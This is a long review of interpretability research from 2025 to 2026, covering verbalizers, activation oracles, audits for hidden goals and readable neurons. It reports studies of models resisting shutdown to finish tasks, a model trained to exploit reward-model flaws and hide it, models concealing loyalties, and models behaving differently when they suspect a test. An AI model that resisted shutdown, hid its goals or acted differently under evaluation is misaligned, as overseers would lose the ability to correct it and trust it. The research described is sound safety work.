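If 30 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the trained network's result is unremarkable. If none do, p is about 0.01. With only three random networks, p cannot be lower than 0.25. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 networks. An autoencoder of the size Korznikov and colleagues used took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training 19 would take nine and a half days, which is feasible for most laboratories.

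A finding can pass this test and still be ambiguous, because several explanations may fit equally well. In the small system where either of two components, A and B, is enough to turn the output on, a circuit with only A is as faithful as one with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. Researchers can settle it by switching on each component by hand while the input is off. Switching on A turns the output on, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Switching on B rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both.

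Méloux and colleagues argue that many improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as limits on the size of probes and comparisons with random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers reinvented case by case. This is their answer to the objection that these defects belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. Such tests are also necessary for those who hold that a network implements one true algorithm and that researchers should simply try to find it, because they still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from its rivals.

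The comparison with the salmon is imperfect, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly acknowledges. The salmon's responses were not real and disappear under a standard correction, but a random network does carry information about the words it receives. A probe or an autoencoder can correctly find this information, and the mistake is to credit it to training. Shuffled labels would be a better control than a random network for the more modest claim that a concept can be read from the activations.

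Méloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. This includes much of what people do with sparse autoencoders. Someone who browses a dictionary for ideas needs a control only before reporting that the model has learned a concept they found there.

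## 2025 to 2026: Prompting first, and how much baselines should decide

Most of the simple methods described so far read a network's activations. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which allows a simpler approach. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including this written reasoning. In 2025 and 2026 these methods worked better than Google DeepMind's interpretability team had expected, and researchers disagreed about how much this should change what they work on.

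### A model that seemed to resist shutdown

In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that several language models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in a simulated computer system. The models were working through maths problems when they received a message saying that requesting the next one would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown, sometimes even when explicitly instructed to allow it. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation.

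Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it learned that the next request would shut down the machine, so a model that obeyed could never submit its answers. The team counted only an immediate request for the next problem as compliance, so a model that looked around first and then complied counted as resisting.

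Methods that use activations are expensive to apply to such a large model, so the team started by reading Gemini's reasoning. When Gemini had been told to allow a shutdown and still didn't comply, it always wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these cases it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team guessed that Gemini didn't know which instruction took priority, and tested this by changing the instructions and the timing:

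| Situation | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing a shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the answers are submitted | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 episodes. In the last three situations, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 episodes each.

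A model's written reasons may not be its real ones, so they are weak evidence alone, and the real test is changing the prompt. No refusals in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true refusal rate of at most about 0.3%, so the prompt changes rule out a drive that often overrides clear instructions in this environment. They are much weaker evidence against a weak drive, because a model that slightly prefers to keep running but cares more about obeying would also comply in the third and fourth situations. The final situation tests for such a preference better because the model has no unfinished task as another reason to resist.

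Part of the improvement may also have come from another instruction in the clarified prompt, which told Gemini to keep requesting problems. It was added because Gemini sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, which counted as resistance. The model may also never have believed the threat was real. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation is possible, but concludes that this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

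Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not always remove it. DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wording in their environment and found that it worked less well than their own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) extended the experiments to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models differed a good deal, and they were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. So the 100% figures depend on the wording, and perhaps on where the instruction appears.

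One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the study's explanation, that Gemini was trying to finish its maths problems, is itself the reason to worry. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off, so a capable system may resist shutdown whatever it is trying to do, an idea called instrumental convergence. On this view, a clear instruction merely outweighs the incentive to resist shutdown in one case.

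A member of the team replied that resisting shutdown for the sake of the current task differs from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment is no longer evidence for that tendency. The two then found a crux of their disagreement. The team member would be much less worried if developers could set a model's goals and constraints just by stating them. The commenter thought a system that concludes anew in every task that it should stay on is about as dangerous as one with a permanent drive to stay on. Someone else suggested creating the conflicting goal through training instead of instructions, which a team member expected would lead to more resistance.

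### Describing activations in words

Because a model's written reasoning can leave things out, several recent tools translate its activations into ordinary language. A second language model, called a verbalizer, receives the activations in place of some of the words in its prompt and answers questions about those activations. The obvious performance baseline is to give the verbalizer the original text instead. If it answers just as well, it didn't need the activations.

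Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, made this comparison for two tools. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into an unmodified language model. Latent interpretation tuning, or LIT, trains the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations of every token. The questions asked for facts such as the currency of a country, and the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under study. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

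| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Same model, text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither tool beat the text-only baseline on average, although with Llama, LIT did better on questions about athletes. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the reconstruction. For four of the six kinds of fact, this worked at least as well as LIT. The experiment shows that LIT could be recovering the text and answering from it, but doesn't prove that it does. Researchers now call this possibility text inversion.

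A better test needs questions that the text can't answer. Li and colleagues made up a set of people and trained models on their biographies, which gave each person's country, favourite food and so on. The prompt contained only a name, so the answer had to come from what the model had learned. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the biographies fitted stereotypes about the names, but only 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. In a third version, with invented names, foods, sports and countries, both tools scored zero on everything.

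In the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers fitted the old stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the name. The researchers also trained the verbalizer, but not the model under study, on the invented facts. A faithful translation should then have contained none of them, but LIT gave the right favourite food 45% of the time.

The zero scores are harder to interpret, because the facts may not have been readable from the activations. On a larger set of invented people, a linear probe correctly answered only about 25% of questions, each of which had up to ten possible answers. The experiments in which the verbalizer drew on its own knowledge are stronger evidence against these tools.

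### Replies and newer tools

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) replied in *Activation Oracles* with a verbalizer trained on about a million examples of several kinds, including yes-or-no questions and predicting nearby words. They tested it on their own version of the shuffled biographies. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14%, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The trained verbalizers had never seen these people in training, so some of the information must have come from the activations. The low scores may partly reflect the models under study, which correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

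The oracles did worse on more realistic tasks. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) compared complete problems with versions that left out necessary information. They inserted the same words into the model's reasoning in both cases, so the text at the tested point was identical even though only one version of the problem was complete. When asked whether anything was missing, the oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases.

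They also asked the oracle why a model was about to change course mid-reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They then changed the earlier reasoning in 15 examples but kept the words at the tested point. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of them, each time by repeating a word from just before that point.

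Another control was to run the oracle without any activations. On questions about topics that Chinese models censor, it did as well or better without them, because the answers were already stored in its weights. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends that every evaluation of such tools include this control and tasks that text inversion can't solve. Some results were better. For example, the oracle could detect steering that was too weak for another language model to detect from the text.

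In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Nanda and Karvonen, blamed part of the failure on measurement. The oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which gave 50% accuracy on a test for sycophancy (a model changing its answer to please the user). But the oracle's relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic cases from the others fairly well (AUC 0.83). Measurement may not be the full explanation, since Jakkli and colleagues had also reported AUC and found only 0.55 to 0.60.

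The amount of input also mattered. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 if it saw only the last token's activation. With activations from the last 50 tokens it scored 2.10, higher than the model itself scored when asked with the full text. So a comparison can also be unfair to the elaborate method by giving it too little input. Bauer and colleagues improved the oracle's training too, but they still find that in many settings people can learn the same information by reading the model's reasoning.

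A newer tool works more like a sparse autoencoder but uses sentences instead of dictionary entries. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance. The descriptions were often wrong in their details, such as naming a particular historical source when the text only discussed the same period. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on their main tests. Those tests can therefore show that the tool improves during training, but not that it is better than reading the text.

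They also used it to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and looked for descriptions that mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of the transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

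A verbalizer that recognised a typical test from the text would produce much the same pattern. The steering experiment is better evidence, because adding a "this is a test" direction to the model's activations made such descriptions more common on all six evaluations, and subtracting it made them less common.

A simpler alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might realize this only when asked, and that a deceptive model might lie. Both objections are reasonable, but only a direct comparison would show how much the tool adds.

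The cleanest way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text fixed and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a secret word. The verbalizer gave three different descriptions for the same text, so it must have used the activations.

A description that uses the activations can still contain false claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of the same description with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. A description can therefore identify an activation and still be wrong about what an auditor cares about. Fraser-Taliente's team advises users to trust general themes that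 recur across several tokens more than individual details.

### Audits for a hidden goal

The value of such tools depends partly on whether they reveal things that developers would otherwise miss. Blind audits are one way to test this. In a blind audit that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, both sparse autoencoders and a plain search of the training data helped teams find a model's hidden goal.

Their model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It was first trained on made-up documents about a fictional study that listed 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. An auditor who noticed the model's use of chocolate in recipes had found a symptom, but to succeed they had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting its reward model.

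Bricken and colleagues later gave the job to AI agents. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fictional study, and failed with one whose training data lacked the study. The autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way to search the data. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind have a similar worry about the original audit, since the auditors had a dataset with some obviously suspicious documents. A developer might not have such documents for a goal that emerged by accident.

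Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with their own tool, which they trained only on general text. Agents that could use the tool and talk to the model could find the underlying goal without seeing any of the model's training data. Autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. When the agents could search only the data from the model's first stage of training, which contained the fictional study, search alone worked well and the new tool added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the tool helped again in this setting.

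This is a good result for access to internals, with some reservations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its information about the fictional study may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations. An auditor may not care, because the information comes from the suspect model either way, but the difference matters for claims about what the activations contain. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from internals, though they checked the new grader against their own judgement of 22 reports. The tool didn't work at a later layer, where its output mentioned particular flaws but not the general idea of exploiting them.

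Results on other models are mixed. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on three kinds of model trained to keep a secret. For models that hint at a secret word, it found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But it matched or beat the best black-box method, which relied on a single simple prompting technique, on only two of the three kinds.

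*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It covers 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, which the models don't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being audited, and they needed no access to its activations. Models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, so success on one model may not carry over to others.

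Tools that use a model's internals have so far helped auditors most when they can't search the relevant training data and the model doesn't reveal its secret in conversation. Even then, tests on models trained to have a secret may overstate how well these tools work, because narrow training can leave a strong, constant trace in the activations. A goal that develops over a long and varied training process may be harder to read.

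### Starting with the simplest method

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their team's reasons for no longer seeking a complete explanation of neural networks. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a proxy task to measure progress on it. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and linear probes, and use more complicated ones only when these fail.

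The shutdown study is one of their examples. Another is their own research on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder with few active entries reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more from practical tasks, on which the results were often disappointing. They think researchers, including themselves, are too fond of complicated methods, though they don't object to those that win on a useful task.

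Proxy tasks can mislead as well. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only detects statements like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every model that lies without writing such a statement. They recommend checking regularly whether the task still represents the real goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the whole approach for relying on such downstream measures.

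Nanda and colleagues require different tests for different kinds of results. Researchers who propose a new method must compare it with simpler ones. Those who claim to understand something about a model should make a prediction that isn't obvious and test it.

In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the comparison with sparse autoencoders concerned only which method to use. Subtracting the direction for "this is a test" raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8%. Beating a baseline can't show whether the model had been behaving well because it recognised the tests. The direction might also contain something that makes a model misbehave, in which case the intervention itself would have caused the 8%. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it happened here.

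### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, the first author of the study of sparse-weight networks, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each attempt gives a little information, and the overall picture can mislead. A debugger lets a programmer stop the program and inspect everything, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects such full inspection to matter most when a model's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, for example when the model may be hiding its aims.

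Gao also argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Since advanced AI may be very different from current models, Gao prefers knowledge that is likely to carry over to it.

Nanda and colleagues worry that ambitious research gives too little feedback. Gao replies that researchers can replace a network's activations with values predicted from an explanation, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance drops. Every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao sees this as room for improvement, but a test that every method fails can't show which is closest to succeeding. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests, and wrong or incomplete explanations have often scored high on those.

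Researchers have made progress on the weaker tests. The circuit for Mary and John had 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. In sparse networks, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the sparse networks were trained to be readable. Gao also concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

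One commenter thought it certainly is, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question reliably requires ruling out effects from elsewhere in the network that would change the answer, and self-repair shows that such effects occur. The commenter saw little difference between Gao's position and the DeepMind team's proposal if Gao would settle for well-supported answers to particular questions.

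Another commenter argued for seeking more than useful signals. If developers use a deception probe to decide which training methods to keep, they may end up with a model that deceives in ways the probe misses. Understanding the cause of the deception could let them correct it directly, and might be harder for a model to evade. This is plausible, but nobody yet understands a frontier model well enough to test it.

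### Curiosity and payoff

Richard Ngo objected to the way Nanda and colleagues choose projects, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. A researcher who considers only plans with a foreseeable benefit within ten years would probably not start such work. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety has given up on solving its central problem and settled for small improvements, though Ngo thinks this is less true of DeepMind's approach than of some others.

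In reply, one participant said that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people believe such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Examples like Newton also leave out the curious people who found nothing. Nanda and colleagues make the related point that persisting with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great.

They nevertheless accept that Ngo may be right about where the largest breakthroughs come from, and they disagree among themselves about how much open-ended research to support. Their claim is about what the next researcher should work on. Interpretability attracts people who enjoy open-ended science, so they expect the field already has too much of it, though they admit this is hard to measure. They suggest that researchers doing exploratory work stop after about two weeks to ask whether the findings help with any task. Researchers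 who still have promising ideas can continue.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic carried out the Sonnet 4.5 audit, takes a position in between. As Nanda and colleagues describe it, the team picks an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries many tools until they understand it. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking the final result but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually successful at exploratory research and doubt that most researchers could relax the rules as much.

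The two camps agree more about evidence than about how to spend their time. For Nanda and colleagues, a proxy task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. Gao's work on sparse networks meets that standard, because it used the circuit for nested lists to predict correctly that the model would fail on long lists. Testing the model on such lists could also have revealed the errors, but not that the model makes them because it averages a signal over the whole text.

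## 2026: Single neurons reconsidered

Gao and colleagues trained their sparse networks to have readable neurons. In 2026 other researchers argued that single neurons in ordinary networks are more useful than the field had assumed after the failures of 2020 to 2023. Some of them showed that neurons can largely replace a learned dictionary in tracing how a model reaches an answer. Nick Cammarata went further and argued that most neurons have one main meaning, but the evidence for that is much less settled.

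### Circuits made of plain neurons

Earlier studies that compared sparse autoencoders with "neurons" often used the outputs of each layer's block of neurons (its MLP). Each output is a weighted sum of the activations of every neuron in the block, so it was a poor baseline for single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the individual neurons' activations, before they are summed.

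They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The measure m is the lead of the right verb over the wrong one:

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

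completeness = [m(model without the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

"Nothing" means every unit is set to its average activation. Suppose the lead is 4 for the whole model, 0 with nothing, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.2 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness 0.05, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0. This version of completeness measures only the effect of removing the whole circuit, whereas Wang's version for the Mary-and-John circuit also requires testing the removal of each subset of it.

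To choose the circuit, Arora and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributes to the lead and kept the units with the highest estimates. The estimate is the difference in the unit's activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient of the lead. If a neuron's activation is 2 for the plural subject and 0.5 for the singular one, and the gradient is 0.4, its estimate is 0.6. They calculated the gradient in two ways. Integrated gradients averages it over ten steps between the two sentences. RelP, a newer method, needs only one calculation because it treats the model's nonlinear parts as constants. RelP therefore picks neurons using a simplified version of the model, but they tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

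With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the mixed outputs, though somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder entries. With RelP, this last difference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately for each word at which it matters. Experiments on two Gemma models supported these findings.

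Much of the advantage that autoencoders seemed to have in circuits came from a badly chosen baseline and a noisy way of ranking units. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new dictionary method with neurons.

However, a small circuit does not show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and French recipes would still work in this test, because the test contains no French recipes.

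They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the unstated step of identifying Texas. The trace gave 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic had found the same six kinds of step in another model, using a transcoder. For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by some factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer. When the researchers suppressed "Texas", for example, the model named capitals of other states.

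Some neurons don't fit their group's name well. One in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". The result for a single "say a capital" neuron is more convincing. Across 50 such questions, changing that neuron's activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases.

### Neurons inside transcoders

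If neurons are good units, a dictionary trained on a layer might contain many of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a dictionary entry a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37.1% for the largest. These features accounted for 58% to 83% of all activity because they were active far more often than other entries.

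Retraining the transcoder from another random seed also tended to reproduce the neuron features, while most other entries changed. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features recur, but their counts support this less well for large dictionaries. With 32,000 entries, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring entries were neuron features. With a million entries, 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring entries were, so about half were not neuron features.

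They then kept only a layer's most active neurons, about 50 at a time. This worked badly until they trained a linear correction for the output. With the correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with a transcoder. The transcoder still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately, so some of what it learns seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

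Neurons did as well as transcoder entries or better on the 113 probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. But a test on 1,500 two-word phrases showed that neurons can score well on such tasks without representing what they detect. Neurons detected the phrases with an average AUC of 0.988, yet the text that activated each chosen neuron most almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder entries, that text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time.

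How readable a neuron looks also depends on which activations one examines. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to tell apart by their examples as transcoder entries were, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder's when they sampled from the full range. A typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder seems to keep only the clearer part of the neuron's activity. Many neurons may have one meaning at the top of their range and several below it, a pattern the toy model's absolute-value network had shown in 2022.

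### The V-shape

Cammarata had co-written the 2020 study of the cat-and-car neuron and worked on OpenAI's attempt to explain every neuron of GPT-2 XL. On 15 October 2026, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". It argues that the field, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes its list of five possible reasons why a neuron may seem to have several meanings:

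- The tools for examining it are bad.
- People have used those tools to write bad explanations.
- The network learned badly, because of its design or its training data.
- The neuron generalised from its original meaning in a few related directions.
- Superposition: the network packed unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time.

Cammarata now thinks that superposition explains little polysemanticity, and that generalisation explains most of what remains once the tools and explanations are better. The essay calls this "recursive generalization". In its main example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these meanings would call the neuron polysemantic. Under superposition, a neuron's meanings need not be connected in this way.

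The essay's best-known case is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cats and cars. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues considered whether cats and cars shared a visual detail and rejected the idea. Cammarata now thinks the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron, while the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

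These images are not equally good tests, because the old and new descriptions agree about several of them:

| Image | "V-shape" predicts | "Cats and car fronts" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat's face | Active | Active |
| Corner of a pool table | Active | Inactive |
| Snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive |
| Rounded cat's face | Inactive | Active |

The pool table, the flames and the train are evidence for the V-shape, since nobody would expect a detector of cats and cars to respond to them. The snail and the dobermann add little evidence. The last image, a cat without the V, would be the most useful. Cat legs, which also activated the neuron in 2020, are harder to explain with the new description.

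According to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V-shape as their common underlying feature. In this more modest claim, the V-shape may explain why the same neuron responds to both without fully describing what activates it. One could test this by comparing how strongly the neuron responds to a cat, a car and a plain drawing of a V, much as the 2020 study did with drawings of curves.

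The essay also mentions more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If that is right, it suggests another explanation for the 2020 observation that a clean car signal spreads into several dog neurons in the next layer. The network may have been grouping objects by pose, not just saving neurons.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that a network could have superposition elsewhere even if each of its neurons had only one meaning. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream, the running total that connects the layers, has only 1,600 dimensions, while the model has 307,200 neurons. If a tenth of those neurons each added a distinct feature in its own direction, the directions would have to overlap, because at most 1,600 can be at right angles to one another. Neurons with single meanings would remove a major obstacle to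 interpreting the network, but they would not refute the hypothesis that it represents more features than it has dimensions.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Reports of the essay often set three figures side by side:

| Model and year | What people examined | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's explanation accounts for over half of the variation in activity | 1.7% |
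| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. In Qwen3-32B, about 7% of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2% to 4%. The essay reports similar results for much larger models, such as Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper.

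thezvi warns that this is not an "apples-to-apples jump", and the criterion is the main reason. Imagine a neuron with an activation of 10 on 10 words in a thousand, all about bargains, of 2 on 490 other words, and of 0 on the remaining 500. Most people would say its main job is bargains. But a perfect prediction of when the text is about bargains accounts for only 45% of the variation in its activity, so the neuron fails the 2023 criterion. The weak activations may be harmless noise or they may be other meanings, and a count of main jobs doesn't have to decide which.

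In 2023 GPT-4 wrote its explanations from a handful of excerpts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that these excerpts left out a lot, since the procedure set negative activations to zero and rounded positive ones to whole numbers from 0 to 10. In 2026 Cammarata had much better AI tools and could spend longer on each neuron.

Counting poles makes sense for newer models, in which a neuron can be strongly active in either direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise treat each neuron as two features. But counting poles changes what the percentage means. If 10% of poles fail, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one failed pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron fail. A neuron whose positive side means cats and whose negative side means tax law would also count as two successes, although few people would say it has a single meaning.

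Both figures are for GPT-2 XL, and the sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore comes from the criterion, the tools and the judgement of the people applying them, in unknown proportions. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 procedure could separate these factors.

Standard automatic tests still give neurons modest scores. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described 100 neurons at a time, then used each description to tell active from inactive examples it had not seen. Its accuracy for ordinary networks was between 57% and 67%, against 50% for guessing. On a Gemma model with only 270 million weights, *DUNE* (2026) reports an interpretability score of 63 for neurons and 73 to 80 for three sparse autoencoders. Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower and more recognisable neurons, so these results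 don't contradict the audit of Qwen3-32B. However, OpenAI's 2023 scores fell as models grew, and a November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues still describes individual neurons as often polysemantic.

### How loose may "one meaning" be?

Neel Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata leaves room for this objection by suggesting, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that two or three meanings in the same neuron should count as a single group because the network treats them as similar.

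Cammarata answers that people have been looking for the wrong kind of meaning. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes the essay's suggestion that neurons are less like nouns than like "control flow", so that a neuron matters for what it lets through to the rest of the network. Researchers could test part of this claim. If the network treats cats and cars as one thing, later layers should use the neuron's signal in the same way for both. If later layers instead combine it with other signals to recover "cat" in one case and "car" in the other, the neuron carries two meanings that the network distinguishes.

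Nanda also doubts that even a good description of a neuron can be guaranteed complete. In a joking example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. Reading neurons one at a time misses anything that only a combination of them represents.

HeadTopics attributes to Nanda the related objection that researchers still have to explain how neurons connect into circuits. Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, in which every explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, and expects the work to get easier as researchers explain more neurons. That may happen, but the number of connections is discouraging. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among 1,000 neurons for subject-verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach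 80% faithfulness. They say that even the neurons in a reasonably full circuit are too many for a person to interpret, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

HeadTopics reports that Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, urges caution until other researchers have validated the findings. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. The companion paper is supposed to supply the details.

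### Descriptions that fit anything

An evaluation would have to account for how good people are at finding common features, even in collections that have none. In the case of the V-shape, Cammarata had known the images for years and found the common feature within seconds of asking what one thing they might be. This could mean that nobody had asked the right question before, but it could also mean that the images have no real feature in common.

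Dean Ball, who is sympathetic to the essay, made up an example in Hyperdimensional of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. These seem unrelated until someone notices that they all come from Italy. Ball uses the example to show how a neuron could make sense in an unexpected way, but it shows equally well how someone could invent an explanation for a neuron that makes no sense.

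Allowing a description a few exceptions makes it much easier to find a theme in unrelated items. Suppose an investigator can think of 1,000 possible themes, and each theme fits a randomly chosen item 30% of the time. A given theme will fit all of eight unrelated items with probability 0.3⁸, so on average only 0.07 of the 1,000 themes will fit all eight. If the investigator may set aside up to two items as "offshoots", about 11 themes will fit on average. These numbers are invented, and real themes are not independent.

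A null control that would reveal this has to contain units that certainly lack a common meaning. A network with random weights doesn't guarantee that, because parts of it can also have accurate descriptions, as the experiments with autoencoders trained on random networks showed.

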